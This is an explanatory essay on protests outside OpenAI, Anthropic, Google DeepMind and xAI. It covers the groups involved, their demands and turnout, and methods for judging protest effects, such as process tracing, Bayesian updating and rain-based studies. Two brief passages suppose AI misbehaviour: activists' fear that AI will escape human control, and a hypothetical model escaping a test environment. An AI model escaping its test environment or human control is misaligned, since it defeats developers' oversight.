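# Measuring the effects of protests aimed at frontier AI labs

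## Which protests have been held outside the labs, and what did they ask for?

Protests aimed at frontier AI labs are marches, pickets, blockades and hunger strikes that activists hold outside the offices of the companies training the most capable AI models. Four labs draw most of them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some people want the labs to pause because they expect AI systems to start doing AI research, improve their own designs and escape human control, possibly causing human extinction. They also point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI.

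The protests began in 2023 as small gatherings and became much more frequent in 2025 and 2026, mostly in San Francisco and London. Supporters credit them with winning concessions, while critics doubt that they matter. Testing either view requires knowing who protested, how many came and what they wanted.

### The groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the three main groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. It campaigns for an international pause on the most powerful AI systems until someone knows how to build them safely. It is a federation of national groups, including PauseAI UK, and it rejects law-breaking. PauseAI US shares the name but runs independently, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British group's review of its own work.

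Former PauseAI members founded Stop AI in 2024 to use civil disobedience, and the group has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI (2025) named three co-founders, Guido Reichstadter, Derek Allen and Sam Kirchner, in a press release for a July 2025 picket at OpenAI. The group wants a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people in all areas.

Stop the AI Race is a separate organisation, despite the similar name. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who has made a documentary about AI legislation, founded the group, which organised the 2026 San Francisco marches. Its marches are legal and peaceful, and their single demand is a conditional pause, in which a lab promises to stop developing more powerful models if every other major lab does the same.

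### From pickets to marches

PauseAI held most of the protests in 2023 and 2024, many of them away from the labs. Its members demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023 and at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In February 2024 they gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because OpenAI had loosened its rules on military use. In May 2024 they protested in thirteen countries ahead of a second summit, in Seoul.

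In 2025, the labs became the usual target of protests. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* covers a PauseAI protest at Google DeepMind in London over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one by the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, outside the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

Hunger strikes followed. Reichstadter ate his last meal on 31 August 2025 and the next day set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took water, electrolytes and vitamins, and left a letter with the lobby guard asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a meeting. Days later Trazzi began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind* reproduces Trazzi's statement that he was fasting "in support of Guido Reichstadter".

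Reports differ on how long the fasts lasted. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI*, Reichstadter had been outside Anthropic for two weeks. However, its reporters spoke to him on Friday 12 and Saturday 13 September, and that Saturday was day thirteen by the start date he gave. He was still fasting and meant to continue until Amodei agreed to meet him, so thirteen days is a minimum. Trazzi had planned to stay for one to three weeks but stopped on about the sixth day, after fainting, on the advice of two doctors. According to the Standard, Sheremet had started at the same time as Trazzi and intended to continue alone. A single figure for the length of "the hunger strike" can therefore be accurate for at most one of the three men.

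Marches became the main form of protest in 2026. On 28 February PauseAI UK and a new British group, Pull the Plug, led a crowd from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross, past the offices of Meta and Google DeepMind. Pull the Plug was founded by Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They care mainly about the harms AI is already causing. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a reporter's account of the day, describes picture-book illustrators worried about their livelihoods walking alongside people afraid of human extinction, and many marchers who brought up data centres and water. Climate activists also joined, and Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) is a media volunteer's account of the march for the group's website.

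Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, covered the march for local television, and exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) reported it in India. On 11 July the group marched again, with a coalition of 13 organisations and a marching band, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two first-hand accounts are by a photographer, Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, and a marcher, Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*.

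The autumn protests were more scattered. On 17 September, Stop the AI Race rallied outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, on its closing day, as KTVU reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (Kafton, 2026), also from KTVU, reported that AI was the main topic inside too. On 20 October, activists gathered at OpenAI as part of a national walkout, which KQED covered in *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The walkout's organiser, Irreplaceable, is a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions.

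On 19 November, five days after a march by tech workers, Anthropic's shares began trading and demonstrators went to its headquarters, where Stop AI members blocked the front doors. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported from the scene that police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. This protest is easy to confuse with one in New York the same day, where police arrested at least four people who had blocked the doors of the Nasdaq exchange in Times Square. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) identified the New York group as Stop Funding Billionaires, which complained that ordinary people's pension money would end up in an AI bubble.

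The table lists the main events at the labs, and Dreamforce. The sources for turnout are in brackets.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Demand | Published turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | Objected to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| From 1 September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI | Stop at once; a meeting with Amodei | One man fasting |
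| From early September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Michaël Trazzi, with Denys Sheremet | Conditional pause | Two men fasting |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google offices, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives to back a pause in principle | About 300 at the peak, 500 over the day (Transformer); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | "Dozens" (Campbell); nearly 200 (exchange4media) |
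| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and coalition | Conditional pause | "Hundreds" (Hunter); "low hundreds" (Sloan); other figures from "more than a hundred" to about 400 |
| 17 September 2026 | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About two dozen (KTVU) |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Irreplaceable | A freeze, and rules from Congress | About two dozen (KQED) |
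| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI and others | Varied; some wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successor | More than 100 (Pho; KQED) |

The November figure has a second source in KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

### Three kinds of demand

What counts as success for a protest depends on what it demanded, and protesters outside Anthropic asked for quite different things in September 2025 and March 2026.

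Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately, and he wanted the company to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiation. He also asked for a meeting at which Amodei would explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. None of these demands depended on what OpenAI or Google did, though The Standard obscured this by writing that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too. Anthropic could have granted the meeting in an afternoon, but slowing down or publishing a better safety policy would not have met his other demands.

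Trazzi, outside DeepMind, asked for much less. He wanted Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, to state publicly that DeepMind would halt development of frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. The protesters who marched in March made the same demand of Amodei, Altman and Musk. Stop The AI Race (2026) phrased it on its event page as a commitment to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same." By July, the version that Sloan copied down had a stricter condition, "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same." "In the world" brings in the Chinese labs, and "credibly" means that a rival's press release would not be enough.

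This demand is deliberately modest. A chief executive could meet it with one sentence, without giving anything up until everybody else agreed, and outsiders could check whether the executive had said it. Sloan, a novelist, wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came to this one because somebody could conceivably meet its objective.

But every lab could make this promise and keep training new models without breaking it, because no lab's condition would have been met. If they had all stopped, the promise would bind each of them to stay stopped. Moving from the first situation to the second requires something else, such as an agreed date and a way to check on rivals. Trazzi treats the promises as groundwork, and told Campbell that he thinks a pause can be enforced after all the labs have agreed to the conditional one. A protest could therefore get everything it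 asked for without delaying any model, so anyone measuring the campaign's success has to say in advance whether the outcome of interest is the promise or the pause.

The London organisers added the missing details of how a pause would work. In the event listing, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, PauseAI UK asked chief executives to support a pause "in principle", on condition that every other player paused at the same time and independent auditors monitored each company and country under an international treaty. This was a request for a statement of support, which is weaker than the commitment that the San Francisco marchers demanded. Sloan found the spirit of the demand in a passage from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, saying that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others verifiably did. Stop the AI Race replied that expecting is not committing. The passage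 comes close to meeting the London demand but falls short of the San Francisco one.

Other protesters want action from governments, which no lab can deliver. Irreplaceable rallied outside OpenAI but wanted Congress to write rules while development was paused. In London, PauseAI (2026) described a pause by the companies as the first step towards binding international regulation and complained that the British government had not even opened a consultation on new law. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would be legally binding. For a march from OpenAI via Anthropic to City Hall, Stop the AI Race also called on San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Success in these cases would be a bill, a treaty or a local order, and a change in a lab's behaviour would be a side effect.

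Some protests at the labs had nothing to do with a pause. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* (March 2026) described demonstrations over OpenAI's military contract when the company replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main supplier of AI services. A count of protests at OpenAI would include these, but an evaluation of the pause campaign should leave them out.

Marchers also don't all support the march's official demand. *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that the London crowd was split equally between PauseAI and Pull the Plug. The 300 or so people there all opposed the way AI is going, but probably rather fewer wanted a treaty-backed pause.

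### How far to trust the crowd counts

Estimates of the July march's size range from "more than a hundred" to about 400. Sloan, who walked the route, guessed "low hundreds", and Hunter, who photographed the march, wrote "hundreds". Four days beforehand, the organisers had expected about 200. None of these figures is a head count. The safest estimate is between 100 and 400 people, with the lower half of that range more likely.

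Part of the disagreement in other cases comes from people counting different things. For London, Transformer's 300 is an estimate of the crowd at its peak, while Pull the Plug's 500 covers the whole day, including the assembly after the march, so both can be right. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's "thousands" is inconsistent with both figures even though she was there, so being present does not guarantee a good estimate. PauseAI, which had an incentive to round up, claimed only "more than 300".

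For the March protest, Campbell's "dozens" describes the people outside Anthropic, the first stop of a four-hour event. The "nearly 200" in exchange4media is suspiciously close to the 189 on the organisers' event page, which is the number of people who registered online. That number includes people who signed up but stayed at home, and leaves out anyone who walked up on the day or used the separate anonymous sign-up page. If exchange4media took its figure from there, both numbers come from one source. The count for 19 November is more reliable because Pho and KQED's reporters both gave a figure of just over 100, although Pho adds that the crowd had thinned a great deal by the afternoon, when the arrests happened.

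Errors of this size make most comparisons between events unreliable. If "nearly 200" people protested in San Francisco in March and "more than a hundred" in July, attendance there fell by up to half in under four months. If "dozens", say 60, protested in March and 400 in July, it grew more than sixfold. The same doubt applies to PauseAI UK's estimate that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. However, attendance in London rose from a few dozen in the summer of 2025 to about 300 in February 2026, an increase too large for miscounting alone to explain.

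## What would show that a protest changed something?

The effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers call the latter the counterfactual. Nobody can observe what would have happened in San Francisco in March 2026 if the marchers had stayed home, and even an exact count of the marchers would not show whether they changed anything. If a lab makes a concession a week after a march, researchers can only infer whether the lab would have made it anyway.

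The evidence people usually cite, that a change came after a protest, is weak because alarm about AI produces both protests and concessions. Suppose a lab discloses that one of its models escaped from a test environment. Activists call a march to demand that the lab slow down, reporters press executives, employees complain, legislators threaten hearings, and a month later the lab promises to slow down. The disclosure could have led to that promise without the march. The disclosure is then a confounder, a third factor that drives both the protest and the outcome.

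Coincidences are also more likely than they look, because activists choose when to protest and what to demand. PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind because it objected to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that has just done something unusually objectionable will probably behave a little better next time, even if nobody protests. Organisers also prefer demands that a lab might grant, and a lab that is already close to granting one may do so anyway.

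Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of research on what social movements achieve, uses a campaign that looks like a clear success to show how hard it is to prove that a protest caused a change. In 1995 Shell announced that it would dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea, and Greenpeace called for a boycott. Drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, particularly in Germany, sales fell within days, and Shell dropped the plan. Giugni points out that nobody can rule out in advance that a third party, such as a leading politician, changed Shell's mind. Still, the fall in sales is a visible link between the campaign and the decision. A street protest by a few hundred people does not reduce an AI lab's revenue in any way that outsiders can measure.

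Even when a protest is large and change follows, it is hard to tell whether the protest caused the change. Giugni cites figures for the East German city of Leipzig, where a demonstration in January 1989 drew 150 to 200 people and the Monday marches that autumn drew between 110,000 and 450,000. The regime fell, but Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms and the cracks in the alliance of communist states had weakened it, and Giugni argues that without them the crowds would not have grown so large. By the same reasoning, AI protests may have grown since 2025 because worry about AI has spread, so their growth is weak evidence of how much they achieve.

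In most campaigns, many influences besides the protests act at once. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunity* lists interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties among those that researchers must separate from a movement's own. Investors, rivals and employees also influence labs. With hundreds of protests to compare, economists can partly separate these influences by using chance events, for instance by comparing places where it rained on the day with places that stayed dry. There have been too few protests at four companies for that, so researchers have to examine each case closely, with a clear idea of what to look for.

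### What counts as a result

Most researchers start from a classification by the American sociologist William Gamson. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* he studied 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for its cause, which he called acceptance, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the campaign or afterwards.

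Gamson distinguished four outcomes, depending on whether a group is recognised and whether it gets what it asked for. A lab would give a full response if its chief executive met the protesters and granted their demand. Granting the demand without ever dealing with them would be preemption. Inviting the organisers onto an advisory panel but carrying on as before would be co-optation. The outcome is collapse when a group gets neither recognition nor its demand.

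Preemption, in which a lab grants a demand but ignores the people who made it, is the hardest of these outcomes to trace to a protest because the lab has good reason to present the change as its own idea. Co-optation is easy to document but may not change how the lab builds its models.

Giugni reviews the finer distinctions that came later. Schumaker divided official responses into access, agenda, policy, output and impact. These categories are useful for studying labs because they separate promising a pause from carrying one out. Kriesi added reactive effects, in which a movement prevents a new disadvantage, and Rucht separated effects on the movement itself from effects outside it. Rochon and Mazmanian included changes in social values. The table translates these distinctions into observable changes at a lab.

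| Type of result | What it would look like at a frontier lab |
|---|---|
| Acceptance, or access | An executive meets the protesters or replies to their letter |
| Agenda | A pause becomes a regular topic at staff meetings, in board papers or in executives' interviews |
| Policy | The chief executive publicly promises a conditional pause |
| Output | The lab acts on the promise and delays a model |
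| Impact | Frontier models as a whole arrive later, or are safer |
| Disadvantage prevented | The lab keeps a safety rule that it had planned to drop |
| Effect on the movement | New members, donors and organisers, or exhaustion and splits |
| Change in values | Employees or the public come to think differently about the race |

Meetings and promises are the easiest outcomes to check, because both sides usually want them known. A prevented disadvantage is very hard to detect from outside, because success means that nothing happens. Giugni also warns against talking about the "success" of a movement when its members want different things. A promise of a conditional pause would please Stop the AI Race but fall far short of the ban that Stop AI wants. Protests can also have consequences that nobody in the movement intended, such as a lab putting more guards on its doors.

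Classifying protest outcomes does not show what caused them. Gamson concluded that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that centralised groups did better than loosely organised ones. When Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data, he found that organisation and tactics made no difference, and that success depended on broad national crises. An AI scare could affect the outcomes of marches on the labs in the same way. Gamson and Goldstone drew opposite lessons from the same 53 groups, spread over nearly a century and a half, so a list of a dozen AI protests is unlikely to show by itself why some succeed.

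### Tracing the causes of a single decision

The alternative is to investigate one decision in detail, which political scientists call process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) suggests starting with a timeline or a good narrative, and stresses careful description of the situation at each important moment, because researchers must describe a change before they can explain it. The researcher then lists the rival explanations and works out what evidence each would have left if it were true, in emails, drafts, minutes, dates or people's memories. A piece of evidence is useful only to the extent that it fits one explanation better than another.

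If a lab promises a conditional pause two weeks after a march, the march may have persuaded or embarrassed the chief executive. But an internal test may have produced a frightening result a month earlier, or the lab may have expected a new law and wanted to look cooperative. Collier distinguishes four kinds of test for such explanations, based on whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The table applies them to the claim that the march caused the promise.

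| Test | Example | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The promise echoes a phrase from the marchers' banners | The march becomes slightly more plausible | The march becomes slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | The people who wrote the promise knew about the march beforehand | The march remains a possible cause | The march is out of the running |
| Smoking gun | The chief executive proposed the promise in an email about the march | This confirms that the march mattered | The march loses a little plausibility, since executives seldom write down their reasons |
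| Doubly decisive | Complete minutes of every discussion give the march as the only reason | This confirms the march and eliminates the rivals | Complete minutes that give other reasons eliminate the march |

Collier teaches the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head. The stable dog did nothing that night, which suggests that it knew the visitor, but this is only a straw in the wind. Someone had also drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only a member of Straker's household could have put curry on the menu, so the suspect Fitzroy Simpson, an outsider, fails a hoop test. Straker couldn't have shattered his own skull. Holmes concludes that the horse killed him, mainly by elimination but with support from a few straws in the wind.

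Ruling out other explanations can show that a protest led a lab to make a promise only if the list of possible causes is complete, and outsiders seldom have such a list. They might rule out an alarming test result and an expected law, for example, without knowing that an investor had privately demanded the promise.

Hoop tests are the most useful of the four tests to people outside the labs because they often depend on dates, which are often public. If the promise appears in a document older than the organisers' first announcement of the march, the march did not cause it. Smoking-gun evidence is mostly in private messages, so failing to find it in the public record means very little unless a lawsuit or leak has made those messages public.

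The strength of a clue also depends on what the researcher already knows. Straker was carrying a surgical knife, which Collier treats as a smoking gun if such a knife is extraordinary and as a straw in the wind if it is merely odd. Similarly, a promise that repeats the protesters' wording is strong evidence of their influence if the phrase had appeared only on their event page, but almost worthless if people in the industry had used it for years.

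A protest's side effects can also help show whether it changed something. A lab that took a march seriously might have briefed its receptionists, circulated a note to staff or prepared answers for the press. None of these leads to a promise from the lab, but finding them would show that somebody inside had noticed the march, and their absence would be mildly discouraging for its supporters.

Collier's original examples assume that only one explanation can be right. In a 2019 addendum he accepted that explanations can also coincide or contain one another, which is probably the usual situation at a lab. For example, a frightening test might have led the chief executive to make the promise eventually, while the march brought it forward by two months. The march's effect would then be the two-month speed-up, which is much less than causing the whole promise.

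### How far a clue should change an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts numbers on words like "slightly" and "strongly". For two rival explanations it takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. With M for the march, T for the frightening test and E for the evidence, the rule is:

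P(M | E) / P(T | E) = [P(M) / P(T)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | T)]

In this example with invented numbers, someone starts out thinking the test is four times as likely as the march to have caused the promise. That puts the odds for the march at 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. The promise came within two weeks of the march. If the march caused it, the probability of a promise that soon might be 60%. If the test caused it, the promise could have come at any time over several months, but 30% is still reasonable because the same scare also brought out the marchers. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the timing improves the odds for the march to 1 to 2, or a probability of 33%.

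Next, a leaked email shows the chief executive proposing the promise because of the march. Such an email might have a 20% chance of existing and leaking if the march caused the promise, and a 1% chance if the test did. The ratio is 20, so the odds rise to 10:1 in favour of the march, or 91%. If no email leaks, the ratio is 80% divided by 99%, about 0.8, and the odds for the march fall only from 1:2 to about 1:2.5.

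Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it. After a march and a test of its models, a lab might publish a general statement about the dangers of AI that seems to answer the protesters. If the lab was twice as likely to publish such a statement in response to the test as in response to the march, the statement halves the odds that it was responding to the march rather than the test.

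Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend that researchers studying real cases compare an explanation with specific rivals, never just with the claim that it is false. For example, a murder suspect's glove at the crime scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, "the protest did not cause the change" is too vague to have a probability until someone says what did.

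Where two causes may have worked together, they suggest listing the possibilities on a scale from mostly one cause, through both about equally, to mostly the other. They also judge each new piece of evidence given what earlier evidence has established, so five news stories that repeat one organiser's press release count roughly as one.

They argue that the four named tests are unnecessary because evidence differs in degree, not in type. They have a point, but the names are still a handy reminder that finding a clue and failing to find it can matter by very different amounts. They also admit that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is quite arbitrary. The numbers are most useful for finding where people disagree. A supporter and a critic of the marches may find that they read the evidence the same way and differ only in their starting odds.

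Fair starting odds for a small protest are hard to estimate. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) used data on 1.2 million protest events that news reports recorded in 218 countries between 1980 and 2020. They note that scholars pay disproportionate attention to large, successful protests and understudy the majority, which are smaller and less successful. Starting odds based on famous victories will therefore be too high. As one remedy, Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting odds.

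A believable claim that a protest changed a lab needs a dated sequence of events, at least one named rival explanation, and some evidence that would have been clearly less likely if the rival explanation were true. A claim that a protest had no effect needs the same support. If a lab kept training models after protesters demanded that it stop, their demand went unmet, but the protest may still have affected what the lab's managers discussed or how many people joined the next march.

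### How 43 campaigns over AI turned out

Pi, Lichner and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such campaigns so far in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), presented at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They gathered 87 candidate cases from a public database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and the press, and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They resolved their disagreements about 12 cases by finding more evidence and discussing it.

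The cases range from benefit claimants fighting a budget formula in Idaho to residents opposing a data centre in Missouri. Pi and colleagues classified the results as individual, such as money or a corrected decision; institutional, such as repair or withdrawal of the system; structural, such as a new law or company policy; or "minimal or unresolved".

In the appendix, 30 of the 43 cases (70%) have at least one code for substantive change, seven are only ongoing, and six have the code for a symbolic outcome or none. The 70% is not the success rate of campaigns over AI, because Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented, high-impact cases and drew partly on earlier research into why institutions discontinue algorithms, which includes many cases where they did.

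Their explanation of why some campaigns did better is more useful. They identified five factors:

- how tangible the harm was, and how clearly it led back to someone responsible
- whether the campaigners formed a visible coalition
- what giving way would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative at hand
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a change
- how the campaigners framed the problem

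A surplus of one factor did not make up for a shortage of another. In 2020 British students took only days to force the government to abandon an algorithm that had downgraded nearly 40% of A-level grades. The harm was immediate, and the government could fall back on teachers' assessments.

Two staff protests at Google are easier to compare, because they involved the same company and similar tactics. In 2018 more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. From 2021, employees protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Its terms prevented Google from withdrawing services in response to a boycott, and Google kept the contract. Pi and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the contract's terms and Google's business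 interests. This is plausible, though Google may also have changed in other ways in the three years between the protests.

Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic is case 42 in the appendix. Case 43 is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Both are coded as having a symbolic or absent response and a symbolic or absent outcome. Pi and colleagues put the strike among campaigns that lacked leverage or a tangible harm to attribute to someone. They say it lasted 30 days, though earlier reports could establish only 13, and they found no report of dialogue with Anthropic. In Gamson's terms, Reichstadter won neither acceptance nor new advantages.

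The letter was visible, with thousands of signatures, including Elon Musk's. Pi and colleagues attribute its failure to its broad demand, its focus on future harms, and its challenge to the commercial direction of the whole industry. Yet their summary credits the letter with catalysing discussion of regulation and safety auditing throughout 2023. Schumaker would have counted that as an effect on the agenda, but Pi and colleagues' scheme has no category for such effects, so the letter gets the same code as a fast that Anthropic apparently ignored. They also don't test whether the letter caused the discussion. ChatGPT was only months old, and people had many other reasons to talk about regulating AI.

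The five factors give a mixed forecast for the conditional pause. The harm that Stop the AI Race fears most has not happened, and no court can enforce a pause because no law requires one. The marchers are better placed than Reichstadter was in how much they ask of the labs, since the promise they want is easy to make. But the factors are conjectures, because Pi and colleagues derived them from the same 43 cases the factors are meant to explain and have not yet tested them on new ones. The researchers also coded what followed each campaign but did not estimate what would have happened without it.

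They also used only public sources, such as news reports, official statements and court documents, which favour high-profile disputes and miss whatever a company does quietly in response. They collected most of this material in December 2025 and a little in early 2026, so it doesn't cover the 2026 marches. It also omits the fast outside Google DeepMind, although that overlapped with Reichstadter's. "Minimal or unresolved" describes what Anthropic had visibly done about one man's hunger strike by about the end of 2025.

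## What have protests by other movements been shown to change?

The 43 campaigns over AI are too few and too different from one another to show how often protests work. Older movements are a better guide because some protested in hundreds of towns on the same day, so economists could compare the towns afterwards. Their findings can give a starting estimate of how likely protests at AI labs are to work, though the strongest findings concern elections and there is less evidence about companies.

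### Using rain to measure a protest

Places with large protests differ from places with small ones in ways that also affect politics. A conservative county will probably hold a bigger anti-tax rally than a liberal one, and will elect more Republicans whether or not the rally takes place. Researchers can use rain to get around this problem, because it reduces turnout and the weather on a particular day has nothing to do with local opinion. If hundreds of towns plan rallies for the same date, rain shrinks some of them more or less at random.

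Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter*, used this idea to study the Tea Party, an American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Its supporters held 542 rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns, and between 440,000 and 810,000 people came. The analysis had five steps:

1. The researchers classed each of 2,758 counties as rainy or dry that day. A county counted as rainy if it had at least 0.1 inch of rain, and 588 did.
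2. Some counties are wet every April and may also vote differently. The researchers therefore calculated how often it had rained in each county on past April days and compared counties with similar chances of rain.
3. They checked that the two groups were alike before the rallies. In the 2008 House elections, Republicans had won 50.4% of the vote in the rainy counties and 51.8% in the dry ones, a gap that chance can easily explain.
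4. They measured how much rain reduced attendance, and how far rainy and dry counties differed afterwards, including in the midterm elections of November 2010.
5. They divided the difference in votes by the difference in attendance to get an effect per protester.

The share of the whole population that voted Republican in 2010 was 1.04 percentage points higher in dry counties than in rainy ones, against an average of about 15%. The Republican share of votes cast was 1.55 points higher. The number of Democratic votes barely differed, so the rallies seem to have brought out more Republicans without converting many Democrats.

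The results imply that dry weather increased attendance by about 0.083% of a county's population, so the last step is:

extra Republican votes per extra protester = 1.04 ÷ 0.083 ≈ 12.6

The estimate of 12.6 votes for each additional person in the crowd has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to about 21. It is also valid only if rain affected votes purely by keeping people at home. But rain could have made those who came less enthusiastic, or discouraged reporters. Newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, a drop of 20 to 25%. If the reduced coverage lost Republicans votes, 12.6 is too high. The 1.04-point difference doesn't depend on this assumption, because it includes every way the weather that day could have affected votes.

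The rallies appear to have changed more than votes. In October 2010, people in dry districts were nearly 6 percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, compared with an average of 12%. Their representatives in Congress cast about one more conservative vote that year, out of the 24 that a conservative group scored. Dry counties also had more local organisers in 2010 and larger rallies that April. Madestam and colleagues think personal contact explains much of this, since many local groups began with people who had met at a rally.

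### Testing the method on days without a protest

One weather system can bring rain to several states at once, so the 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent observations. This can make a coincidence look statistically significant. A placebo test repeats the analysis on dates with no protest to show how often that happens.

Madestam and colleagues tested whether rain on each of 627 April days between 1980 and 2008 predicted the 2010 vote, as if the rallies had been held on that day. On 3.7% of those dates, rain appeared to reduce the Republican vote by more than it had on the real date. On 9.1%, the apparent effect in either direction was larger than the estimate for the real date. A result this strong would therefore appear by chance about one time in eleven, whereas the standard calculation had put the probability at less than one in a thousand.

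The Tea Party study gives stronger evidence that protests build movements than that they win a particular number of votes. Only 1% of the placebo dates had a larger apparent effect on rally attendance than the real date, and 4.8% had a larger one on the number of local organisers. None matched the real date on all the outcomes combined.

The evidence from the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did much worse on this test. Klein Teeselink and Melios used rain to estimate that an extra 1% of a county's population protesting raised the Democratic share of that year's presidential vote by 3.3 percentage points. They repeated the analysis for nine fortnights outside the main period of protest. In six of the nine, rain had a statistically significant association with the vote, when chance alone should produce fewer than one such result. The association for the fortnight beginning 29 April, about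 a month before the protests started, was nearly as large as the one during the protests.

Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that this is partly because weather persists. If a wet April tends to precede a wet June, rain in April will predict rain on the day of a protest and so seem to affect the election. They may be right, but the counties with unusual weather that spring may also have been moving towards the Democrats for some other reason, and the analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study is therefore weak evidence that the protests changed votes, even though its main estimate is precise.

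Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) studied the first Earth Day, when millions of Americans joined environmental demonstrations on 22 April 1970. They compared places where it rained that day with places where it didn't, using surveys from 1977 to 1993. Support for environmental spending was lower where it had rained, but the difference was clear only among people who had been young in 1970. Rain that day also predicted more birth defects in the 1980s, which they attribute to weaker demonstrations leading to weaker environmental protection and more pollution. Rain on other days predicted neither outcome, so the Earth Day results passed the placebo test that the Black Lives Matter results failed. The pollution data are less convincing, because only one of the five pollutants examined, carbon monoxide, changed significantly, and two moved slightly in the wrong direction.

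For the Women's March of January 2017, Larreboure and González found that rain did not predict attendance, perhaps because the marchers were so determined. They instead used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather conditions that did. This method is more flexible than a simple comparison of wet and dry places, so it can more easily find an effect by accident. They estimated that an extra 1% of the population marching raised the vote share of women and candidates from under-represented groups by 12.7 points in the 2018 elections. One of their more cautious estimates is 9.6 points for women's vote share.

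Only the Tea Party and Women's March studies use a sound method and give comparable estimates of the effect per protester. Their average, using the more cautious Women's March figure, is an increase of about 12 percentage points in vote share for every 1% of the population that protests, with a standard error of 4. If two equally precise studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, including them would lower the average to 6.4 points, which would not be statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.11).

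Both estimates also come from nationwide American protests whose supporters already had candidates to vote for. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and scholars tend to study large, successful protests, as Cantoni and colleagues noted.

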